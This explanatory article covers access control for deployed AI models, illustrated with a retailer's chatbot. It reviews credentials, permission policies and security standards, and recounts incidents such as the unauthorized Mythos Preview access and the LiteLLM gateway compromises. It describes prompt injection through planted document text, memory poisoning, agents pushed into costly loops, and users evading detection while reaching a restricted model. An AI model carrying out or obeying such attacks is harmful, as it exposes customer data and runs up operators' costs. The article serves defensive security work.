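# Access control for deployed AI models

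## What counts as access to a deployed model?

Access control for deployed AI models restricts which people and programs can use a running model and what each can do with it. A deployed model is loaded in a computer's memory, usually in a data centre, and answers requests as they arrive. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Each inference occupies expensive hardware for a time, and somebody pays for that time.

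Access control is much older than AI. *Access Controls*, an entry in the AI security guide from the research organisation RAND, defines access controls as measures that restrict systems, data and physical spaces to authorised "individuals, devices, processes, or other entities". Processes are important for AI models because requests to a model usually come from another program.

An online retailer might have a customer-support chatbot on its website that uses a model rented from a provider. The provider accepts requests at a network address called an endpoint and has issued the retailer an API key, a long-lived secret string that identifies the retailer's account. When a visitor types a question, the chatbot application adds the retailer's standing instructions, looks up the returns policy and perhaps the visitor's order, and sends all of this to a gateway, a service between callers and models.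 The gateway holds the API key, applies the retailer's limits and forwards the request to the endpoint. The provider runs the model, returns an answer and charges the retailer by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

Before the model runs, the provider checks who is making the request (authentication) and decides what that requester may do (authorisation). Here the provider checks the key, finds the retailer's account and looks up which models the account may call. Anyone who holds an API key without further restrictions passes both checks, whether or not they work for the retailer.

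Security engineers try to limit the damage with least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. *Least privilege*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". By that rule, the chatbot's key should work only for calling one model, not for creating new keys or raising the spending limit.

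### Four kinds of access

"Having access" to the retailer's model can mean having any of four abilities, which require different protection.

One kind of access is the ability to send inputs to the model, which a website visitor or anyone with the API key can do. The sender gets an output and uses computing time. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, covers this ability under "model access control" and recommends restricting inference to approved and identifiable users. It allows an exception for models that must stay open to the public. A shop's support chatbot could qualify, since requiring a login would drive customers away. Even then, OWASP recommends telling callers apart so that the operator can limit each one's use and trace incidents.

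**Changing settings or instructions.** An employee who can edit the chatbot's standing instructions, swap the model or alter the reference documents can change the answers that every later visitor gets, without sending the model a question. Outsiders who can only send inputs can sometimes gain the same ability. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* gives an example close to the retailer's situation. Several support agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out steps) share one store of product knowledge. An attacker sends in a support request that contains a made-up returns policy, and an agent saves a summary of it to the shared store. Other agents then quote the false policy to other customers until somebody deletes the entry.

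**Reading logs and connected data.** Anyone who can read a support chatbot's logs can see the names, addresses and complaints in its conversations, along with any order records the application attached before sending them to the provider. The model's answers can also reveal this data, so OWASP advises that document retrieval should follow the access rights of the person asking. For example, a question from one department should not retrieve files that only another department may see.

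Search indexes need the same care. Many chatbots find relevant documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. OWASP cites researchers who recovered roughly 50 to 70% of the words from sentence embeddings, and up to 92% of short inputs exactly. Given those figures, the retailer should treat a leaked index as a leak of the documents themselves.

**Copying the weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and together they are the model. A thief who copies them can run the model on other hardware, where the provider's access checks, usage limits and monitoring have no effect. This is a different problem from the other three kinds of access, because the provider can cancel a stolen API key but has no comparable way to recall a copied file. OWASP makes the same distinction. Its model access control covers who may query the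 model, while separate controls protect the stored file. The retailer in the example never holds the weights, so it cannot lose them, but it can lose control of the other three kinds of access.

The distinction between using a model and having a copy of it is less clear in one case. Someone who can only send inputs to a model can still train an imitation on its answers, if they ask enough varied questions.

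### Direct and indirect paths

The four kinds of access describe what a person can do, while the path describes how they reach the model. A direct path is a call to the model's own endpoint. An indirect path runs through something else that can call or change the model, such as an application, a gateway, a supplier or an agent. The retailer's developers, who have a key for testing, have a direct path, and the visitor who asks about a late parcel has an indirect one.

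MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, makes a similar division. It groups the ways of reaching a model under the heading "AI Model Access". An attacker may need to get into the system that houses the model, or may reach it through a public API or a product that contains AI.

The catalogue has separate entries for the last two. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* covers the direct path, which it describes as "legitimate access to the inference API", so an attacker can be a paying customer. *AI-Enabled Product or Service* covers using a product to reach the underlying model, and notes that the product may reveal details of the model or its outputs in logs or metadata. A further entry, *Full AI Model Access*, covers attackers who have the model's parameters and architecture, and corresponds to copying the weights.

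An attacker can combine the two paths. MITRE points out that many applications rely on the same few models and so share their weaknesses. An attacker who wants to manipulate the retailer's chatbot can open an ordinary account with the same provider, look for a weakness over the direct path, where the retailer's logs would not record the activity, and then try it on the retailer's website.

MITRE also lists access to the physical environment. If a model works on data from the outside world, an attacker can influence it by reaching the place where the system collects that data, such as the area in front of a camera. Someone who writes documents that a text chatbot reads is in much the same position.

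On an indirect path, the provider generally learns little about the end user. The chatbot's requests arrive with the retailer's key, so the provider can authenticate only the retailer. The retailer has to determine, in its own application, whether a visitor is a customer with a late parcel or a programmer looking for free computing.

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also write Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with the service behind it and built a substitute that needed no API key, which Soltan described as "free inference via fast food". Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected the chatbot to an open-source coding tool. Chipotle soon changed its product to block this access.

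Nobody had guessed a password to use Chipotle's chatbot. Legal experts who spoke to Gizmodo thought a computer-crime case over its use was unlikely because the bot was free and open to the public. One of them, Yafit Lev-Aritz of Baruch College, saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's public invitation to do the same to other companies. Lev-Aritz also said that the activity had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. The case is good evidence that strangers can use an open chatbot as a general-purpose model, but not that this is always expensive.

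### Everyone and everything that can reach the retailer's model

Three harms can follow when access is too loose. Unauthorised use means somebody uses the model without permission or for a purpose the owner did not allow. Exposed data means private material reaches the wrong reader. Resource exhaustion means using up computing capacity, quota (the total use allotted to an account over a period) or budget, so that legitimate use slows or stops. The table lists the retailer's paths and the most worrying harm on each.

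| Who or what | Path to the model | What it can do | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Direct, with a key for testing | Send inputs, edit instructions | Unauthorised use, if a key leaks |
| Cloud account | Direct, with administrator rights | Create keys, switch models, raise limits, read logs | All three |
| Gateway | Direct, on behalf of other callers | Send inputs with the retailer's key, record every conversation | Exposed data |
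| Website visitors | Indirect, through the chatbot | Send inputs | Resource exhaustion |
| Contractor | Direct or indirect, depending on what the retailer handed over | Change the chatbot, read logs | Unauthorised use after the contract ends |
| Agent | Indirect, for the customer or employee it serves | Send many inputs, call other systems | Exposed data |
| Documents | Indirect, as part of the model's input | Alter what the model does | Exposed data |

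The cloud account the retailer uses to rent the model and its other computing is the most powerful entry and perhaps the easiest to forget, because the people who log in to it seldom think of themselves as users of the model. An administrator who never asks the chatbot anything can still issue a key to a stranger. The gateway is similarly powerful because it holds a single key for all the retailer's applications. This saves the retailer from storing a copy in each application, but it also means that a break-in at the gateway exposes all of them at once.

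A contractor's access can outlast the work it was granted for. Suppose the retailer hired a small firm to redesign the chat window and gave it a key for testing. The work ended in spring, but the key still works in autumn because nobody made a note to cancel it. RAND includes "deprovisioning", the removal of identities and rights that nobody needs any more, among the usual components of an access system. This job has no deadline, and the retailer notices nothing when nobody does it.

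If the retailer replaces its question-answering chatbot with an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, a visitor who can influence the model may also be able to influence the order and refund systems. MITRE notes that an agent may have tools that its users cannot reach directly, and that attackers may exploit the agent to reach them.

Documents belong on the list even though they have no account and send no requests, because their text can reach the model. The chatbot application copies text from a supplier's product sheet into the model's input, and a model does not reliably separate information from instructions. A sentence planted in the sheet could lead the chatbot to disclose part of a customer's record. With an agent, planted text could also run up costs. MITRE describes attackers using such text to make an agent call other services needlessly or hand tasks to itself in an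 endless loop. OWASP notes that "Authentication confirms identity, not intent", and checking credentials does little against these attacks because the request really does come from the retailer's own application.

### Why the cost of a request raises the stakes

The owner of an ordinary web page can usually let anybody load it, because each load costs almost nothing and about as much as the last. A request to a large model costs a noticeable amount, which varies with how much text goes in and comes out.

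Anthropic, one of the large providers, charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Pricing*. The same source lists the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, but Haiku costs five times as much when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 and $40. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000.

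One visitor to the retailer's chatbot asks about a late parcel. The question, instructions and order details total 1,000 input tokens, and the reply is 200 tokens. Another visitor pastes in a research paper and asks for a detailed rewrite, which takes 125,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

| Request | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | $0.0002 | $0.008 | $0.016 |
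| Rewritten paper | $0.0875 | $0.70 | $1.40 |

If the retailer rents Opus 5.5, a thousand questions about parcels cost it $8 and a thousand rewritten papers cost $700, but a limit that counts only requests would treat the two groups alike. The range is wider for someone who has stolen a key and can choose the model, because the most expensive request in the table costs 7,000 times as much as the cheapest. This is a practical reason for least privilege, since a key that works only for Haiku 5.5 limits both the thief's choice of model and the price of each request.

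Computing capacity can run out as well as money. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* calls AI systems "expensive bottlenecks" because many depend on large amounts of specialised hardware that a flood of requests can overload. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes attackers who deliberately drive up a victim's costs, with many simple queries or a few demanding ones. The bill rises further if the victim's system automatically adds machines under load. MITRE distinguishes this from resource hijacking, in which intruders want the computing for themselves. The programmers who borrowed Chipotle's chatbot wanted the computing and had no evident interest in running up the company's bill.

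The intruder's motive makes little difference to the retailer's bill. If the account has no spending cap, the retailer pays for everything the intruder uses. If it has a cap, the intruder's requests count towards it, and the chatbot stops answering customers once the cap is reached.

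## How does a service decide who may use a model?

A provider's service checks each request in several ways before running the model, because inference is the expensive step and refusing a request afterwards would save no money. Providers arrange the checks differently, but typically the service checks the network connection first, then the caller's identity, and then the caller's permissions and limits.

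### One request from start to finish

Suppose a visitor has asked the retailer's chatbot about a late parcel, and the retailer's gateway is sending the question to the provider's endpoint.

The service checks where the connection comes from. If the retailer has registered the gateway's network address with the provider, someone who copies the API key can't use it from home. Otherwise, the key works from anywhere on the internet. A network check is weak protection by itself, because it admits everyone on the permitted network, including an intruder who has taken over one office computer.

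Next, the service authenticates the caller by checking that the credential is genuine and still valid. Without this check, anyone who discovers the service's address can use the model at the service owner's expense.

The next step is authorisation, in which the service checks whether the account may use this model and this function. RAND lists advice from OWASP to refuse access by default and to check permissions on every request. If a service mistakenly checks only that a caller has an account, the chatbot's credential could be used to rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions as well as to send questions. If it checks the function but not the particular item, a customer who may read their own saved conversation could read a stranger's by changing the conversation number in the request. RAND's *Operate*, a list of controls for AI systems in use, includes both mistakes among the threats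 that restricting access should reduce. Long random conversation numbers help, but the service should still refuse a customer who guesses a stranger's number.

The service then compares the account's recent use with its rate limit (a cap on use in a given time) and its quota. Without limits, one permitted caller can crowd out the others or run up an unplanned bill.

The model runs only at this point, and inference contains no permission check that the retailer can rely on. If the chatbot application includes another customer's order in the input, the model may repeat it, even with instructions to protect privacy. Before building the input, the application must therefore decide who may see which data.

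Finally, the service writes a log entry with the account, the time, the model and the result. OWASP recommends recording failed attempts as well as successful ones. Repeated denied requests may be the first sign that someone is trying out a stolen key. Without a log, the retailer would see the misuse on its bill but could not tell which credential caused it. Logs for AI models also need more detail than most, because the same input can produce different outputs. OWASP advises recording each output with its input, the model version and the settings, so that an investigator can work out what happened.

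### Four kinds of credential

The gateway in this example authenticates by sending an API key with every request. The key is simple to use and works until someone revokes it. Engineers have several alternatives, which differ mainly in how much a thief can do with a copy of the credential.

An access token is a credential that usually expires within hours. Programs often get one through OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access. The version for programs acting on their own behalf is called client credentials. The gateway sends its name and a secret to an authorisation server, which returns a token that is valid for, say, an hour and only for certain operations. The gateway uses the token to call the model and fetches a new one when it expires. The long-lived secret goes only to the authorisation server, so it is exposed less often than an API key.

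With workload identity, the retailer does not have to store a secret, so a programmer cannot accidentally publish one. The cloud platform that runs the gateway already has a record of which program it started and on which machine. The platform signs a short-lived statement of these facts, and the model service accepts its signature.

Mutual TLS authenticates the caller at the level of the connection. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity, using a certificate. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents a certificate and signs some data to prove that it holds the matching private key. The key never leaves the caller's machine, so somebody who records the requests learns nothing they can reuse.

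| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | What a thief gains | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Until someone cancels it | Often the whole account, unless the owner narrows it | Use until cancellation | Delete the key, which stops every program that shares it |
| Access token | Minutes to hours | The operations that the server listed when issuing it | Use until expiry, or longer if the thief also has the client secret | Disable the client secret and wait for expiry, or have the service check with the issuer |
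| Workload identity | Minutes to hours per signed statement | Whatever the policy grants that program | Use until expiry, or longer for an intruder who stays on the machine | Remove the program's permissions or shut down the machine |
| Mutual TLS | Days to years, depending on the certificate | None by itself, so a separate policy must set it | Nothing from the certificate alone, but full impersonation with the private key | Put the certificate on a revocation list that services check |

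A credential's lifetime matters a good deal when nobody is monitoring its use. Suppose an API key leaks at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the retailer notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A thief who uses the key to have Opus 5.5 rewrite one research paper a minute, at $0.70 each, spends $2,646 of the retailer's money. If the thief had instead stolen an access token that expires after an hour, the retailer would lose at most $42.

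Short lifetimes also make up for a weakness in revocation. Many services check an access token's signature themselves, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but a service can go on accepting a token after the issuer has cancelled it. OWASP wants agents' credentials to be revocable in real time, replaced automatically, and each tied to the environment in which the agent runs. It prefers mutual TLS or signed access tokens to shared, unchanging API keys. The same reasoning applies to the retailer's gateway, which also runs without a person present to type a password.

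OWASP concedes that some older services accept only unchanging keys. In that case, the retailer can still give each application its own key, restrict each key to one model and one network address, and replace the keys regularly. It can also combine methods if the provider allows it. For example, an access token tied to a certificate is useless to a thief who lacks the private key.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

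A credential identifies the account, but the service also needs rules for what the account may do. RAND describes three ways to write these rules.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job. Every developer at the retailer gets the same permissions, and an auditor who wants to know who can edit the chatbot only needs the list of developers. Roles become awkward when there are many exceptions. If permissions depend on three jobs, three models and whether the work concerns the test or the live chatbot, the retailer could need 18 roles, one for each combination.

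Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request based on attributes of the caller, the resource and the circumstances. A single rule can let developers edit a chatbot's instructions if the chatbot is a test version. This approach needs far fewer rules, but it makes it harder to see who can do what. Anyone who can change the attributes can also change who gets access. For example, a developer who can relabel the live chatbot as a test version can then edit its instructions.

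Relationship-based access control grants access based on a person's connection to a particular thing. A customer may see an order because she placed it, and an employee may open a file because he works on the project it belongs to. This method suits chatbots that retrieve documents, where the right answer depends on who is asking. It works only if somebody keeps the records of those relationships current.

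RAND also lists OWASP's advice to prefer attributes and relationships over roles where appropriate. For a company with three kinds of caller, roles with a few added conditions are probably enough.

### A policy for the retailer

The retailer wants to give its developers, its chatbot and a data analyst different access. It could use the small policy in the table below, and the service would refuse anything the table does not list.

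| Caller | Models | Functions | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | Send inputs, edit instructions | Test version only |
| Chatbot | Haiku 5.5 | Send inputs | Through the gateway only |
| Analyst | Opus 5.5 | Send inputs, read logs | Logs of the analyst's own projects only |

Somebody now uses the chatbot's credential to send a research paper to Fable 5.2 for rewriting. Authentication succeeds because the credential is genuine, but the policy allows the chatbot to use only Haiku 5.5, so the service refuses the request before the model runs. This saves the retailer $1.40. If the caller instead sends the request to Haiku through the gateway, it succeeds and costs the retailer about 9 cents.

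A developer then tries to correct the returns policy in the live chatbot's instructions. The service refuses because developers may edit instructions only in the test version. This restriction will be inconvenient when the returns policy changes, so the retailer could let developers propose changes to the live version and have a second employee publish them. This arrangement is called separation of duties. A December 2025 NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity lists separation of duties and least privilege as principles for managing permissions.

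Finally, the analyst asks for last month's logs from a project on delivery complaints. The analyst is on that project, so the service allows the request. If the analyst moves to another team and somebody updates the project list, the service will deny the same request without anyone editing the policy.

### Enforcing the policy in several places

A table of permissions has no effect until software enforces it. OWASP recommends enforcing it at the gateway, the application and the model's endpoint, so that one failure does not expose the model. In the retailer's case, the application would check that a visitor is signed in before fetching an order, the gateway would check which application is calling, and the endpoint would check the gateway's credential. If an engineer accidentally made the endpoint reachable from the internet, strangers would still need a valid credential.

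The layers are worth having only if they check different things. If all three accept the same API key, someone who steals it can pass all three.

OWASP also wants operators to make it harder to open many accounts, because an attacker with many accounts can get around per-user limits. Its example is an attack that needs 10,000 requests. At one request a minute per account, the attack takes about seven days from a single account, which gives the operator time to notice. An attacker with ten accounts would finish in under 17 hours.

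OWASP suggests three obstacles: multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and identity verification. It gives no measurements of how well they work. They also inconvenience honest customers. A shop would hesitate to ask for a passport before answering a question about a parcel, but providers of very capable models may think the inconvenience is justified.

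OWASP allows two exceptions to model access control besides models that have to stay public. The law may forbid restricting access, or the physical setting may already restrict it, as with a hospital diagnostic device that people can use only in person. If the company that deploys a model can check users better than the company that provides it, OWASP advises stating in writing that the deployer is responsible for checking them. This applies to the retailer, because the provider cannot tell the retailer's visitors apart.

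The guide describes the limitations of access control. Insiders can misuse their own accounts, and attackers can take over other people's. Some attacks happen inside a permitted session, for instance when the chatbot reads a document containing planted instructions. A company can estimate the remaining risk by asking how likely an attacker is to already have an account, take one over or get round the checks.

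### What RAND, ISO, NIST and ETSI require

The main guidance on AI security consistently recommends that organisations restrict who can use a model, though some of it is more specific than the rest. It focuses less on how much a permitted caller may use the model.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific guidance. It matches security controls to each phase of an AI system's life. For models in use, it has one list of controls for internal tools and another for products that outsiders use. The internal list includes restricting the model to authorised users. The external list omits this, presumably because many products are for the public, and instead includes giving each application its own credential with only the privileges it needs. The retailer should read both lists because it has an internal tool for its analyst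 and a public chatbot.

Both lists also cap the number of requests from any one source. RAND's shorter *Baseline Security Controls* omits this cap. A company that adopted only the baseline would control who can use its model, but a permitted caller could still leave it with an unlimited bill. A company that relied on RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* for the deployment phase would have a different gap, because the guide's advice for that phase covers encrypting and storing the weights, which prevents copying but does not restrict use of the running model.

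OWASP matches its own model access control to five controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls for organisations. These cover access policy, identities, access rights, restrictions on information and separation of duties, and OWASP considers the match complete. A company that already controls access to its other systems properly therefore needs no new principle for its models, but it has to remember to include them. OWASP finds no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27002 for rate limits.

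ISO has since added a standard on AI. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives the publication date as 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's summary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, such as poisoned training data, model theft and planted instructions, with about a page on each. The consultancy criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Access control has to deal with both, including forgotten keys and dishonest employees with valid logins. ISO 27002 is therefore probably still the more useful of the two for deciding who may use a model.

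NIST's December 2025 draft ranks security outcomes by priority. For protecting AI systems, NIST gives top priority to managing identities and permissions, and the lowest to authenticating users and services, where it considers standard practice sufficient. In NIST's view, the new problem is that AI systems need identities and permissions of their own, so that an organisation can trace what each one did. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to the project's web page, *Cyber AI Profile*.

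A separate NIST project adapts the institute's general catalogue of security controls to AI. In an outline for the project, NIST (2026) suggests giving each inference service a unique identity and restricting it to the data and computing resources it needs. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST has planned a volume on generative AI, which would cover the retailer's chatbot, and intends to finish the series in 2027. NIST's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft later than the January outline. NIST has renamed both projects because an executive order in September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

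*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and choose appropriate measures to secure APIs, models and data. Operators must also log what their systems and users do. Developers that offer an API to outside customers must protect the model against attacks through it, for example by limiting the rate of access. The standard recommends, but does not require, keeping a log of changes to a model's standing instructions.

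ETSI leaves the choice of credential open, so a company using a single API key and one using short-lived certificates could both argue that they comply. RAND's lists would give the retailer more immediate practical guidance, but ETSI's standard is more useful in a contract because the retailer can require a supplier to meet it. ETSI says that a company working with an outside provider should check that the provider follows the standard.

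### Knowing who is calling but not why

The main objection to relying on access control is that authentication confirms identity but not intent, and this is true of any single request. A thief who has broken into the retailer's gateway can use the chatbot's credential to send short questions to Haiku 5.5 without violating the policy. A paying customer who plans to misuse the answers can also comply with the policy, as can a legitimate program that has read a planted instruction.

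Access control reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but its larger benefit comes after something has gone wrong, when separate keys help the service find and stop the source. Suppose a retailer's developers, analyst and customer chatbot all share one key, and use of the model suddenly rises tenfold. The log would show only that the retailer's key made ten times as many requests. A tighter limit on the key would slow down customers as well as whoever caused the rise, and cancelling it would switch off the chatbot.

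If the retailer's chatbot and test accounts each have their own credential, the log shows that the extra requests come from one developer's test account. The retailer can then cancel that credential without interrupting the chatbot. A low limit on test accounts, set in advance, would have contained the problem before anyone looked at the log. Identifying each caller makes limits, tracing and revocation possible, but someone still has to set the limits and read the logs.

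Rate limits, log review and revocation work best against misuse that takes many requests. If a single answer reveals a customer's address, the harm is done before anybody reads the log, and OWASP acknowledges that rate limits do not affect attacks that need only one attempt. Revocation also has little effect when the user can open another free account in a minute.

### Models that anyone may use

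The retailer's chatbot has to answer people who have no account, but only those visitors are anonymous. The provider still authenticates the retailer, and the retailer's gateway authenticates the chatbot application. A public chatbot therefore does not need a public endpoint or a key in the web page, where any visitor can read it.

OWASP suggests telling anonymous visitors apart by their network address or by a device fingerprint, which combines details of the browser and hardware. Both methods can group different people together or count one person several times. Hundreds of people in one office may share an address, so one heavy user could exhaust the limit for all of them. A single person can also change addresses and look like many. OWASP also suggests capping the total use by all visitors, to catch what the individual limits miss. This cap protects the retailer's budget, but a determined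 visitor can use it up and leave nothing for the others.

The retailer can also ask for a login only when a visitor needs something private. Anyone could ask about opening hours or the returns policy, but a customer would have to sign in before the chatbot looked up an order. Under the relationship rule, the application then fetches only orders that the customer placed. An anonymous visitor can still use the chatbot for free computing, as the programmers did with Chipotle's, but cannot see anyone's order through it.

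## How do people reach a model they were never given access to?

Every system with a valid credential for a model passes on some of its access. The retailer's gateway lets the chatbot application use the model, the application lets visitors use it, and anyone who can log in to the gateway's machine can also use it. These people don't have to bypass the provider's checks, because their requests carry a valid credential.

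The number of people who can use a model is usually much larger than the number of credentials the provider has issued. Some people reach the model through suppliers, gateways and applications. Others hold an old key or account that gained access when the owner of that key or account enabled a new service.

### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

A supplier often needs access to a model to do its job. For example, a contractor that evaluates a model has to send it inputs, and the provider may let the contractor decide which employees do the work and how they protect their logins. If the contractor's controls are weak, unauthorized people can reach the model through the contractor even when the provider's own controls are strong.

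On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 partners besides Anthropic and mentions about 40 further organisations.

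Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had viewed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the person also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

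Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's article on the group involved. Bloomberg's source describes a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of them. The group guessed where Mythos Preview was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers with training. The source said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, and that it had avoided cybersecurity questions and asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

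An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. In this statement, the company did not confirm that outsiders had used the model or address the claim about other unreleased models. Still, the evidence that the group had access is fairly good, because Bloomberg saw a demonstration.

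It is less clear how the group got in. SiliconANGLE reports that the group combined a contractor's credentials with details from the Mercor breach, while The Next Web emphasises the guessed address. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security says the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that one worker at the contractor got in and then opened the model to others.

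Some of these versions may describe the same event. A request to a hosted model usually names the model in its address or text, so guessing the address and changing the name could be the same action. Letting other people in is a separate problem that needs a different fix.

If the contractor's genuine login worked for a model that nobody had assigned to it, the service must have checked that the account existed but not whether it could use that model. Keeping the model's address secret would only have delayed the group, but requiring a separate permission for each model would have stopped it even if it guessed the address.

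If the worker was instead entitled to use Mythos Preview and shared the login with friends, per-model permissions would not have helped. Anthropic or its contractor would have needed credentials tied to one person's device, or someone to notice that one account was in use from several places.

Some access controls are only policies, such as a rule in a contractor's handbook, but a permission check at the provider's endpoint works whether or not the contractor's staff follow the rules. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, was therefore too sweeping when he told SiliconANGLE that the incident shows access controls to be "a policy, not an architecture".

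The risk of a leak also grows with the number of approved users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, who considered a leak bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 50 organisations each let 50 people use a model, and each of those 2,500 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does is about 92%.

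Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. It is still unknown when the access ended, which contractor was involved, and whether other groups did the same.

The retailer can apply the same controls to the small firm that redesigned its chat window. It can give the firm a credential that works for one model, only from the firm's own machines, and only until the contract ends. The expiry date is particularly useful because it takes effect even if nobody remembers to revoke the credential.

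### Gateways as a concentrated risk

A break-in at a gateway exposes every application behind it, and the damage is greater if the gateway holds keys for several model providers.

Workload identity leaves no long-lived key for a thief to copy, but an intruder's software on the gateway's machine can often request short-lived credentials from the cloud platform, as the gateway does.

KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces an investigation by the security company Darktrace into a hijacked gateway. The gateway ran the open-source program LiteLLM on a rented Amazon machine. The machine's identity gave it access to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models and connecting them to company data.

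The machine accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet. Darktrace saw many very short connections, which suggested that somebody was guessing passwords. The machine then downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an address that appeared to host cryptocurrency-mining software. Minutes later, on 12 June 2026, it began contacting a mining pool, a service that shares out mining work. Darktrace alerted its customer, and the machine later went offline.

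This case involved one gateway, and as far as Darktrace could tell, the intruder wanted only to use its processor. Darktrace had no logs from the machine itself and could not confirm that the intruder got in by guessing a password. The next day, someone using a different account's long-lived key tried and failed to list and run Bedrock models, but Darktrace did not find enough evidence to connect the two events. The case is good evidence that an ordinary break-in can reach a machine with access to models, but it provides no evidence that this intruder used them.

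Sean Malone, the security chief at BeyondTrust, said in SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) that security teams had been watching this pattern of intrusion since at least 2018. In Malone's view, the gateway matters only because of its "blast radius", the amount of damage that one break-in can do.

Attackers can also reach many gateways at once through the software those gateways run. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of the gateway software LiteLLM on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions contained code that searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (settings where programs often keep their API keys). The code sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

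The attacker seems to have started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when it prepared new releases. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the company did not fix which version of Trivy it used, so it picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process and could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attacker used those credentials to upload the malicious versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's main source code.

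PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems. Companies that ran its official packaged gateway were not affected, because that gateway specified exact versions of the software it needed. The incident probably exposed far fewer gateways than LiteLLM's total number of users would suggest, although the notice gives no count.

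The LiteLLM incident may be connected to the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. Mercor confirmed that the incident had affected it, according to Kyars (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by Cybernews. If the attackers used the incident to get the Mercor data that later helped the Discord group, then a compromised scanner at the gateway's developer contributed to the group finding a restricted model. This sequence is plausible, but nobody involved appears to have confirmed all of it.

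Attackers deliberately look for gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on them, including on the LiteLLM gateway. Attacks on decoys don't show how often attackers succeed against a well-run gateway.

The retailer's most important control is to keep remote login to the gateway's machine off the open internet. Next, it should limit what the gateway can do. Splitting one key into five helps with tracing, but doesn't protect against a break-in if the gateway holds all five. If the retailer ran separate gateways for its public chatbot and its analyst, an intruder on the chatbot's gateway could use only the cheap Haiku 5.5. The retailer should set the spending limit at the provider, where an intruder on the gateway cannot raise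 it.

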